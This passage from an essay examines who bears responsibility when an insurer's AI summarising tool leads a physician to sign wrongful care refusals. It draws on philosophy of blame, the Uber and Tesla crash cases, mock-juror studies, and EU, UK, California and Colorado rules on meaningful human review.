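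One of their own examples shows the difference. One author's uncle braked for a yellow light, and the lorry behind crashed into his car. By the definition, the uncle was responsible because he could have driven on, and the lorry driver was not, because the lorry could not have stopped in time. Jiang and Naumov add that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known how much inertia a lorry has. That may be a fair point, but the definition does not take such knowledge into account.

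The physician could have prevented every wrongful refusal by approving exactly the requests that the tool had wrongly marked for refusal, but only in the sense that anyone can open a combination lock by entering the right numbers. The physician would have to know which requests the tool had marked wrongly. Suppose two stroke patients have identical summaries, but one can walk unaided and the other cannot stand. A physician who relies on the summaries has to make the same decision for both, and will be wrong about one of them.

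The physician signs about 120 refusals in an eight-hour shift. If a complicated file takes half an hour to read, the physician could read sixteen at most, even by neglecting all the other cases. The physician could therefore have opened any one of the files, but not all of them. Because the definition applies to one decision at a time, it makes the physician responsible for every error in the shift, including many that they would have had no time to find.

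Refusing to sign can also put a reviewer's pay or job at risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) distinguish options that are merely unattractive from "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Opening the file is a real option, even if it means missing the hourly target. The risk of losing a bonus is a weak excuse for not opening it, though the risk of losing one's livelihood is a better one. Either risk can reduce the reviewer's blame, but the reviewer still has a choice.

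If the definition also required knowledge and time, the physician would often not count as responsible, which would leave a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. In their example, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg would kill the fish in a river. If the first factory dumps its waste, the second can no longer save the fish. But the first could not have guaranteed their survival either, because the second might have dumped its own waste later. Neither is responsible by the original definition. Yet if the first had held back, the second would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call the first factory second-order responsible.

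The insurer's manager resembles the first factory. A slower pace would have guaranteed that any wrongful refusal came from a physician who had had time to read the file, though a careless physician might still have refused the care. The manager is therefore responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. Jiang and Naumov prove that when agents act one after another, each only once, someone is always responsible at some level. Their proof covers only the simple definition of responsibility. If responsibility also depends on what the agents knew, there may still be cases where no one is responsible at any level.

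### Four gaps at one insurer

The argument so far has mostly been about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that there are four gaps and that even systems that do not learn can cause them.

In a culpability gap, something has gone wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Complicated technology creates new excuses because it makes outcomes harder to predict and control. The stroke case is not a complete culpability gap, because the physician has only a partial excuse and no one else has any.

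A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their decisions to others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses a diagnostic system and cannot tell the patient what the diagnosis is based on. If the stroke patient asked why the insurer considered more rehabilitation unnecessary, the physician could repeat the summary but could not explain why it left out the most important fact. This gap would exist even if the refusal had been correct.

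A public accountability gap is a similar failure by people who exercise public power and must answer to a forum in Bovens's sense. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion moves from the officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private contractors that keep their methods secret. The insurer faces a version of this problem if it runs a Medicare Advantage plan, because it then uses software bought from someone else to make decisions about publicly funded care.

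Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. People can fall short of it because they do not recognise the duty or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A developer might sincerely believe that checking the summaries is the customer's job. The manager knows that reviewers skip the files but has targets to meet. This failure comes before the others, and in the stroke case it caused them.

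Closing one gap can leave the others open. The insurer could pay for the patient's broken hip and still be unable to explain the refusal. It could also make the tool fully transparent and still give the physician no time to study it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that a technical fix or a new liability rule is enough to close the gaps.

### Sceptics about the gap

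Sceptics about responsibility gaps deny either that they arise or that they matter. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues both that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), denies Sparrow's claim that commanders lack control over what autonomous weapons do. He argues that a commander who can decide whether to deploy the weapon has some control over whether it causes harm, and may be responsible simply by being in command. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue more broadly in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that either no one is to blame for the harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real danger is a "control gap", in which a machine has less control than it should and therefore poses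 an unacceptable risk.

Indirect blame fits the insurer well, because the company chose the tool, set the pace and never measured the results. But this is blame for a policy, so a patient who asks why the insurer refused *their* request will hear whether the average result was acceptable. Many people may each bear only a small share of the fault for that average.

Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, so people who should not be blamed may still have to answer for what happened. Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) illustrates these forms with Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant named April. Herbert may be a fitting target of blame, he may be the one who can explain the decision, or the decision may reflect what sort of person he is. In a second version, which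 Kozlovski takes from other philosophers, Herbert follows an accredited hiring tool that is biased against Black women.

If Herbert does not know about the bias, he is hard to blame, and the rejection reveals little about his attitudes towards Black women. He can still answer April's complaint, but he cannot give her the true reason because he does not know it. Tigard is right that someone can be made to answer, but how useful the answer is depends on what that person knows about the tool.

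Perhaps someone can volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), doubts that people can take on blame and punishment in this way, but argues that they can take on a duty to answer, even after the harm has occurred. A chief medical officer could take on that duty for an insurer's AI tool. The physician's signature is a poor substitute, because someone who must sign 120 refusals a day to keep a job has not taken on responsibility voluntarily.

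Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks why responsibility gaps would be bad if they existed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer several reasons. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people who want someone to blame may pick a scapegoat. A sceptic could answer that the law can compensate victims and penalise companies without finding anyone at fault. The worry about scapegoats is harder to dismiss when a tool only recommends, because the reviewer who signed the form is an obvious person to blame.

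Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise them as arguing that if society sets a tolerance for failure as low as is technically feasible, and the makers meet it, some accidents will be nobody's fault and will wrong no one. They object that this assumes an answer to the difficult question of what reasonable care means for AI. If engineers set the tolerance, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame when the public would disagree. This is a good objection to how Simpson and Müller would decide which harm is blameless, but not to their claim that some harm is. In any case, an insurer that never measured its tool's accuracy cannot claim to have met any tolerance.

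John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he observes that some choices involve a moral loss whichever way they go, and that making them is a heavy burden. An official with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients faces such a choice. Handing the choice to a machine might spare the official that burden without moving it to another person.

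The insurer cannot use Danaher's argument as an excuse, because the patient was entitled to the care and approving it would have wronged nobody. The argument also gives little support for having humans review tragic choices. If the official must sign the machine's recommendation, they carry the burden again but make less of the decision.

### What fair blame requires

Sterz and colleagues list four conditions a reviewer must meet to reduce risk effectively. The last column shows how they apply to the insurer's physician.

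| Condition | What it means | The insurer's physician |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a relevant difference | Can reject the refusal |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | Does not know that the summaries drop notes |
| Self-control | Can decide on an action and carry it through | Probably less able to concentrate by the hundredth case |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests due weight | Wants the right result, but also wants to meet the target |

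Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, a reviewer who is too poorly informed to catch the tool's errors cannot be fully to blame for missing them. But a reviewer may be fully responsible and still make the system worse. For example, someone who oversees university admissions may meet the first three conditions and deliberately override high rankings for applicants of colour.

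They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. Knowing only that tools make mistakes seems too little for blame, since every tool makes mistakes and knowing this gives a reviewer no reason to open one file rather than another. But a physician who had been warned that the summaries often omit therapists' notes, and who had time to look for the note, would have little excuse for signing a stroke patient's refusal without looking.

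In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) also hold that being in the loop is not enough for control. They set two conditions, which apply to a whole system of people, software and procedures. "Tracking" means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons and facts. "Tracing" means at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it.

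A simple test of tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the decision changes. The insurer's system failed to track the most important fact in the file, because the refusal would have been the same whether the therapist's note described a patient who walked easily or one who could not stand.

Tracing fails in a different way. The developer understood the flaw but may have thought that checking was the insurer's job, while the physician accepted responsibility for the decision but did not know about the flaw. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the same split in automated driving, where managers may have the technical knowledge but lack the motivation to prevent accidents, and drivers may have the motivation but lack the skill. Not feeling responsible should not excuse the developer. Tracing makes more sense as a duty to ensure that at least one person has the relevant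 knowledge and also accepts responsibility, and those who neglect that duty are to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also use tracking to find people whom an inquiry might overlook. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the operator on board, who had failed to intervene. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona had allowed it to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and Arizona share some of the blame and owe the victim's family an explanation.

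### Being able to contest the tool

Whether a reviewer can contest the tool's output also affects how fair it is to blame them. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision support, interprets tracking as requiring that systems adjust to factual or moral input. A physician who enters the therapist's note should see the recommendation change, or at least find out why it does not. Kozlovski likewise says tracing may require ways to give feedback and contest outputs.

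Kozlovski's main point is that the reasons for and against a decision do not always favour one option, which makes contesting a tool's recommendation harder than it sounds. Two applicants may be good in such different ways that neither is better overall. A reviewer who prefers the second applicant then cannot show that the tool was wrong to recommend the first, only that both choices are reasonable. If the organisation lets reviewers override the tool only when they can prove an error, the tool's recommendation will stand in every such case, and the reviewer's judgment will have no effect even though their signature implies that it does.

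Paperwork can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a recommendation stand if they think they could not explain their objection well. An insurer that demands a written reason only for overruling the tool should therefore accept more of the blame when its physicians agree with it too often.

### How much of the gap survives

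The claim that nobody can be responsible is much less convincing for assisted decisions than for machines that act alone. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, formalize this contrast with four requirements: people are responsible only for what they helped to cause, their responsibility cannot exceed what they could predict, someone bears a substantial share for every type of outcome, and the shares account for all of the responsibility. They prove that no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet all four once the AI agents in a group pass a threshold of autonomy and people and agents influence one another in a loop, though it is possible below that threshold.

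A tool that only recommends should fall below the threshold, because autonomy in their model depends partly on how often an AI acts in ways its supervisor would not approve. But if a reviewer approves everything, any tool would seem to act only in approved ways, so the theorem cannot distinguish meaningful review from nominal review. It also does not follow that the reviewer is the right person to blame, since the second requirement limits the physician's share of the blame to what the physician could foresee.

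In a case like the insurer's, somebody is usually at fault, but often it is not the reviewer, or not mainly the reviewer. A smaller gap in responsibility remains, however. Suppose the developer tests the tool thoroughly and discloses that 1% of its proposed refusals are wrong, and the insurer gives its physicians enough time and warns them where to look. Out of 10,000 proposed refusals, 100 would be wrong. If careful physicians caught 60 of them, 40 patients would still lose care they were entitled to. The insurer's executives are responsible for accepting that risk, but if accepting it was reasonable, no one is to blame for any of the 40 refusals.

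When an error is blameless, correcting it and explaining it to the patients matters more than whether we call it a responsibility gap or an accident. Such errors will probably make up a growing share of the total as tools improve. Testing can remove the flaws that developers know about, and the mistakes that remain will increasingly be ones that even a careful reviewer cannot recognise.

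## Whom do people blame when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong?

Jurors, prosecutors and newspaper readers may blame the wrong person for a mistaken decision. Many writers on AI expect them to blame whoever was closest to the machine. That expectation comes mostly from accidents involving planes, reactors and cars, and researchers have only recently begun to test it in experiments with AI.

### Sponges and crumple zones

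In 1969 a New Jersey driver named Milton Packin appealed a speeding ticket, arguing that the cruise control had been driving. The judge held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* treats this as an easy case because Packin had switched the device on and set the speed himself.

Elish and Hwang's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015) traces the history of the autopilot and finds that pilots kept the responsibility while software took over more of the flying. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Other rules require an autopilot to leave the pilot three seconds to correct a malfunction when cruising and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no research behind those intervals. Their term "liability sponge" comes from this history.

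*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) added an explanation of who benefits when the human operator is blamed. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and, with it, the people who designed and managed it. Elish is writing about public perceptions more than legal liability, so a person can be a crumple zone without being sued.

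Blame can fall on the pilot without anyone intending it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot that gives the pilot the required number of seconds to take over has worked correctly, so whatever goes wrong next looks like pilot error. Elish's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the startled pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

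Quartz points out that if a court must blame either the driver or the designer, designers have an incentive to give the driver just enough control to be blamed every time. An insurer that gives its physician four minutes to review and sign a decision does something similar, whatever its motives.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to soften a collision it could no longer avoid, and had switched off the automatic braking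 that Volvo had built into the car. That left Vasquez to prevent the collision, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. The agency states that it does not assign fault or blame, but many readers will take "probable cause" to mean blame.

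Officials had placed the blame on Vasquez much earlier. Within days of the crash, Elish notes, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. A year later Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*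 (2023).

Vasquez fits Elish's idea only in part. A moral crumple zone is someone with limited control, and Vasquez could have watched the road. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means Uber should have expected it. Vasquez was at fault, but the authorities prosecuted only her, which spared Uber a criminal trial over a risk it had created. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber still settled with Herzberg's family, and the governor barred the company from testing in Arizona.

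### A jury that blamed the company too

A year after the Tempe crash, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, which it imposed only on the company, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

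*Benavides v. Tesla* does not fully support either side of the argument. A crumple zone is supposed to protect the company by putting the blame on the person nearest the machine. The driver did receive two thirds of the blame, but this did not protect Tesla.

Vasquez and McGee made much the same mistake, so legal procedure probably explains much of the difference in who was blamed. In Arizona, prosecutors decided whom to charge and did not charge Uber. In Miami, the victims' side sued Tesla, and the jury had to decide what percentage of the fault was Tesla's.

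The verdict may not stand. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to cut the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. They argue that such awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's cap. A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

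### Where blame for the AI goes

The court could not find the software itself at fault in either case. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame when they cannot place it on an AI system. They recruited 199 American adults as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories about generative AI. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants divided the legal fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user who gave it instructions, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

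Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. When they answered a second time, these 69 had to assign the AI's share elsewhere. The table shows three participants whose first answers about the leaked manuscript were identical.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
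| Participant A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not allowed |
| Participant B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not allowed |
| Participant C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

Participant A gave all of the AI's share of the blame to the company that deployed it. If everyone should do that, then participants B and C both shifted blame onto the victim and the user. By that standard, the shift occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%).

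But B only scaled up the three remaining shares to total 100%, leaving the humans' blame relative to one another unchanged. If scaling up is the right baseline, only C shifted any blame. On this measure, blame shifted in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. The wide range therefore comes from applying two standards to the same answers. The higher figure depends on the idea that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss but do not commit to.

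Even the lower figure may be too high. Every participant lost the option of blaming the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much people change their answers just from doing the task twice. The 26 answers are only about 7% of those that passed the checks.

All four stories were about harm to consumers or customers, and none included a professional who had to approve the AI's output. In the stroke case, the closest parallel would be a juror who blames the insurer's tool, learns that a tool cannot be at fault, and shifts its share of the blame to the physician, or to the patient for not appealing. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show how common it would be.

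### Physicians on trial

Two other experiments did concern professionals. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommends a treatment, a physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

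In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to judge a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The percentages are the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
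| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who made the same mistake as the AI were blamed about as much as those who had no AI, since chance could explain the small differences between the top two rows. Radiologists who missed something the AI had found were blamed much more. This gives reviewers who mainly want to avoid blame a strong reason to follow the tool.

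In the brain-bleed story, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% when they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. In the cancer story, the drop was small and could have been due to chance. The insurer's physician could not tell a jury how often the tool was wrong, because the insurer never measured its accuracy.

Both experiments covered only the physician's liability, so they show how severely people judge the professional who made the decision, but not whether people would rather have blamed the hospital or the developer.

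### Who looks like the cause

People may blame the person nearest the harm because that person seems to have caused it, but who chose how to act can matter more than who was nearest. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second study, some participants read that the user had also told the AI to hack the accounts. They rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62, although the AI still did the hacking and was closer to the harm.

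A reviewer's position is the reverse of this user's, because the tool proposes an action and the person carries it out. Carro and Lagnado also tested this arrangement, with the AI giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking, and participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause. This is the best experimental support for the idea that people will blame a reviewer for following a machine. The experiment still differs considerably from the stroke case, since anyone who hacks a bank knows that it is wrong, while the insurer's physician did not know that the summary was incomplete.

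Another version of the story also mentioned the AI's developer. Participants then gave the user a smaller causal role, while their ratings of the AI stayed about the same. So the user may get some of the blame simply because nobody has mentioned anyone else. A disciplinary hearing about one physician's signature also leaves out the developer.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether people blame machines as much as humans. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people in each. One compared AI advisers with human advisers, and the other compared AI decision-makers with human ones. Participants blamed the AI systems and the humans to a similar degree, but thought the humans had more of a duty to protect the defendant's rights and prevent further crimes. Neither experiment shows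 how people would divide blame between an AI adviser and the judge who took its advice. Nguyen and colleagues cite one driving experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

### When blame reaches the nearest person

Blame does not reliably fall on the nearest person, as Elish acknowledges with the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Newspapers reported a computer mistake, and patients sued the manufacturer. Nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the publicity, which gave investigators time to find the software error. The operators' only sign of a malfunction was also patients' complaints of pain.

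Lawsuits over autopilots have also had mixed results. Elish and Hwang found that in early cases the defendant was typically the airline, even when people suspected the autopilot. One court upheld a verdict against an aircraft manufacturer because it found enough evidence that the autopilot had caused a malfunction. A crash usually destroys such evidence, and when it is missing, courts have tended to blame the pilot. The people who signed fraud findings, insurance refusals and arrest warrants generally suffered no known penalty.

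A moral crumple zone is most likely to form when an accident makes news quickly, before anyone has examined the design, and the operator has visibly done something wrong. This happened in the Tempe crash, where video of Vasquez looking down was on television within days. It rarely happens with a wrong insurance refusal, and the patient may not even learn which physician signed it. That physician is less likely than a test driver to face public anger, but is probably no safer from an employer or a court that examines only the signature.

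Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that people instinctively blame the technology, which lets institutions avoid responsibility by saying that the algorithm made the decision. They propose treating the public's complaints as evidence of what went wrong. For example, if staff say that they could not change a system's decision, its design has probably taken too much authority away from them. This is a sensible use of complaints, but the article is an opinion piece without new data. The instinct to blame the technology also looks weaker than they suggest, since nearly two thirds of Nguyen and colleagues' participants never blamed the AI.

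### How responsible reviewers feel

Reviewers also judge themselves, and one hope behind human review is that people who feel responsible will take more care. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a tool's design affects that feeling. Each of 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble. After each one, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions but never the right one, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The researchers rigged the last flight so that every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were.

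Participants who were allowed only one action felt less responsible for the crash than any other group. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Yet on the first nine flights, they had chosen the right action more often and more quickly than the other groups. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in felt responsibility or accuracy.

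This creates a dilemma for designers of human review. In the safest arrangement, people did not feel responsible and had little reason to. Giving them a second option restored the feeling but lost the gain in safety. Faas and colleagues ask whether a law should require a person at all if the system is safer only when that person has no choice. An organisation that keeps the person there anyway and blames them for the next crash has created a moral crumple zone.

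The dilemma is usually less stark than in the experiment, because the experiment's AI never ruled out the right action. If a real tool sometimes rules it out, removing the person's choice also removes the chance to correct the mistake. The participants were also not trained drone operators, and no real drone crashed.

People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, so a designer could easily make people feel responsible by adding a useless alternative. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their own participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

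## When does human review count in law?

Human review can affect which laws apply to a decision, even if the reviewer never changes the outcome. Several privacy laws give people rights against automated decisions, such as a right to an explanation or an appeal, but only where no person was really involved. An insurer that puts a physician's signature on every refusal can argue that its patients have no such rights. If courts accepted any signature as human involvement, companies could cheaply avoid these laws by employing someone to sign decisions with little review.

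Other laws require a person to review the decision, and an insurer with only a nominal reviewer breaks them. Both kinds of law need a definition of review, and legislators in Europe and the United States have defined it quite differently.

### Real and apparent involvement

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish whether a person is in the loop from whether a person appears to be, two questions that people usually treat as one. They count someone as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases, a stricter definition than Crootof and colleagues use. Most of the examples in the table come from *Strange Loops*.

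| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a judge hearing a case | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a chatbot that passes for a person |
| **No person appears to be involved** | "Faux automation": a robot that a distant driver secretly steers | "Full automation": a lottery |

("Skeuomorphic" describes a new thing that imitates the look of an old one.) The insurer's refusals belong in the top row. Which column they belong in depends on what the physician does before signing, but the stroke patient receives the same letter either way. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a false appearance of human judgment deprives people of a meaningful chance to contest a decision. That appearance also makes it harder for the public to debate whether they want machines to make such decisions at all.

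They admit that their table simplifies, since a person can be more or less in the loop. The insurer's physician, who is free to open any file but has time to open very few, is hard to classify. A legal test still has to treat that physician as either in the loop or out of it.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. These exceptions are narrower when a decision uses health data, because the organisation then needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European insurer would therefore gain a great deal from showing that a physician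 took part in a decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European privacy regulators don't treat every decision with human involvement as exempt. Under their 2018 guidelines, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". If staff routinely apply the machine's output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

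In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had investigated the drivers and made the decisions. A lower court had believed this, but the appeal court held that, on the evidence Uber had offered, the human involvement was not much more than a "purely symbolic act". In a companion ruling the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about their work.

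The Uber ruling is useful because the company had to prove that its reviewers had done something. An insurer in that position would need more evidence than a reviewer's signature, and a schedule of fifteen cases an hour would count against it.

Eight months later, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score, which predicts how likely a person is to repay. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied a number. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score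 and SCHUFA would not have had to.

By the same reasoning, the recommendation to refuse the stroke patient's rehabilitation could be the legally relevant decision, even though a physician signed it afterwards. The developer wouldn't necessarily be responsible for it, though. If the developer only processes files on the insurer's instructions, the Article 22 duties would usually stay with the insurer, unlike in the case of SCHUFA, which is a separate business that decides for itself how to use its data.

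The court did not specify what counts as "strongly". The rate of agreement between the tool and the reviewer is ambiguous evidence. If 5% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer will agree with 95% of them, and one who signs everything will agree with 100%. In a single case, agreement is almost no evidence of whether the reviewer thought about it.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define meaningful involvement any further, but it lets ministers do so by regulation.

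It also makes the answer matter less for most decisions. A British lender may now use a fully automated system to refuse a loan, as long as it tells the applicant and lets them comment, have a person intervene and contest the result. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so a British health insurer has nearly as much reason as before to show that a person was involved.

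### California's two laws

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology apply from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business makes a significant decision without "human involvement". To count as human involvement, the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it along with any other information relevant to the case, and have the authority to decide differently if the analysis calls for it.

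The insurer's physician has the authority but fails the second part, because the physician did not read the patient's full file, which is obviously relevant. Whether the physician meets the first part is arguable, because the physician can understand a one-page summary but does not know what such summaries tend to leave out.

A business whose reviewers meet the definition is exempt from the regulations. It need not tell people about the tool beforehand, explain afterwards how it used the output, or offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. If a business wrongly decides that its nominal review meets the definition, the people affected aren't told that a tool was involved, so they have little reason to ask what the reviewer did.

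The regulations would probably not help the stroke patient in any case. As Zweifel-Keegan notes, they cover health-care services but, unlike Colorado's law, do not list insurance. California's privacy statute also exempts much of the medical information that other laws protect.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120) has applied since January 2025 to health insurance plans the state regulates. It forbids a software tool to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, by "reviewing and considering" the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

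The statute does not expressly require the physician to open the original file, so the insurer could argue that the one-page summary counts as the patient's history. The summary omits that the patient cannot stand, so the patient could answer that reading it is not enough to consider their individual circumstances. The patient has the better argument, but clearer drafting could easily have made it unnecessary.

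SB 1120 also places duties on the insurer that a physician's signature cannot satisfy. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes and revise it to make it more accurate. The insurer in the stroke case never measured accuracy, so it would break this rule even if its physicians read every page. A plan must also give the treating clinician the name of the professional responsible for a refusal. This helps a clinician who wants to dispute the refusal, but it identifies the physician rather than the manager who set the pace of reviews.

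### Colorado's definition

The most detailed definition of review is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026 and which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. "Meaningful human review" requires a person with the authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision, who also:

- considers "relevant, available primary evidence";
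- has training in conducting the review;
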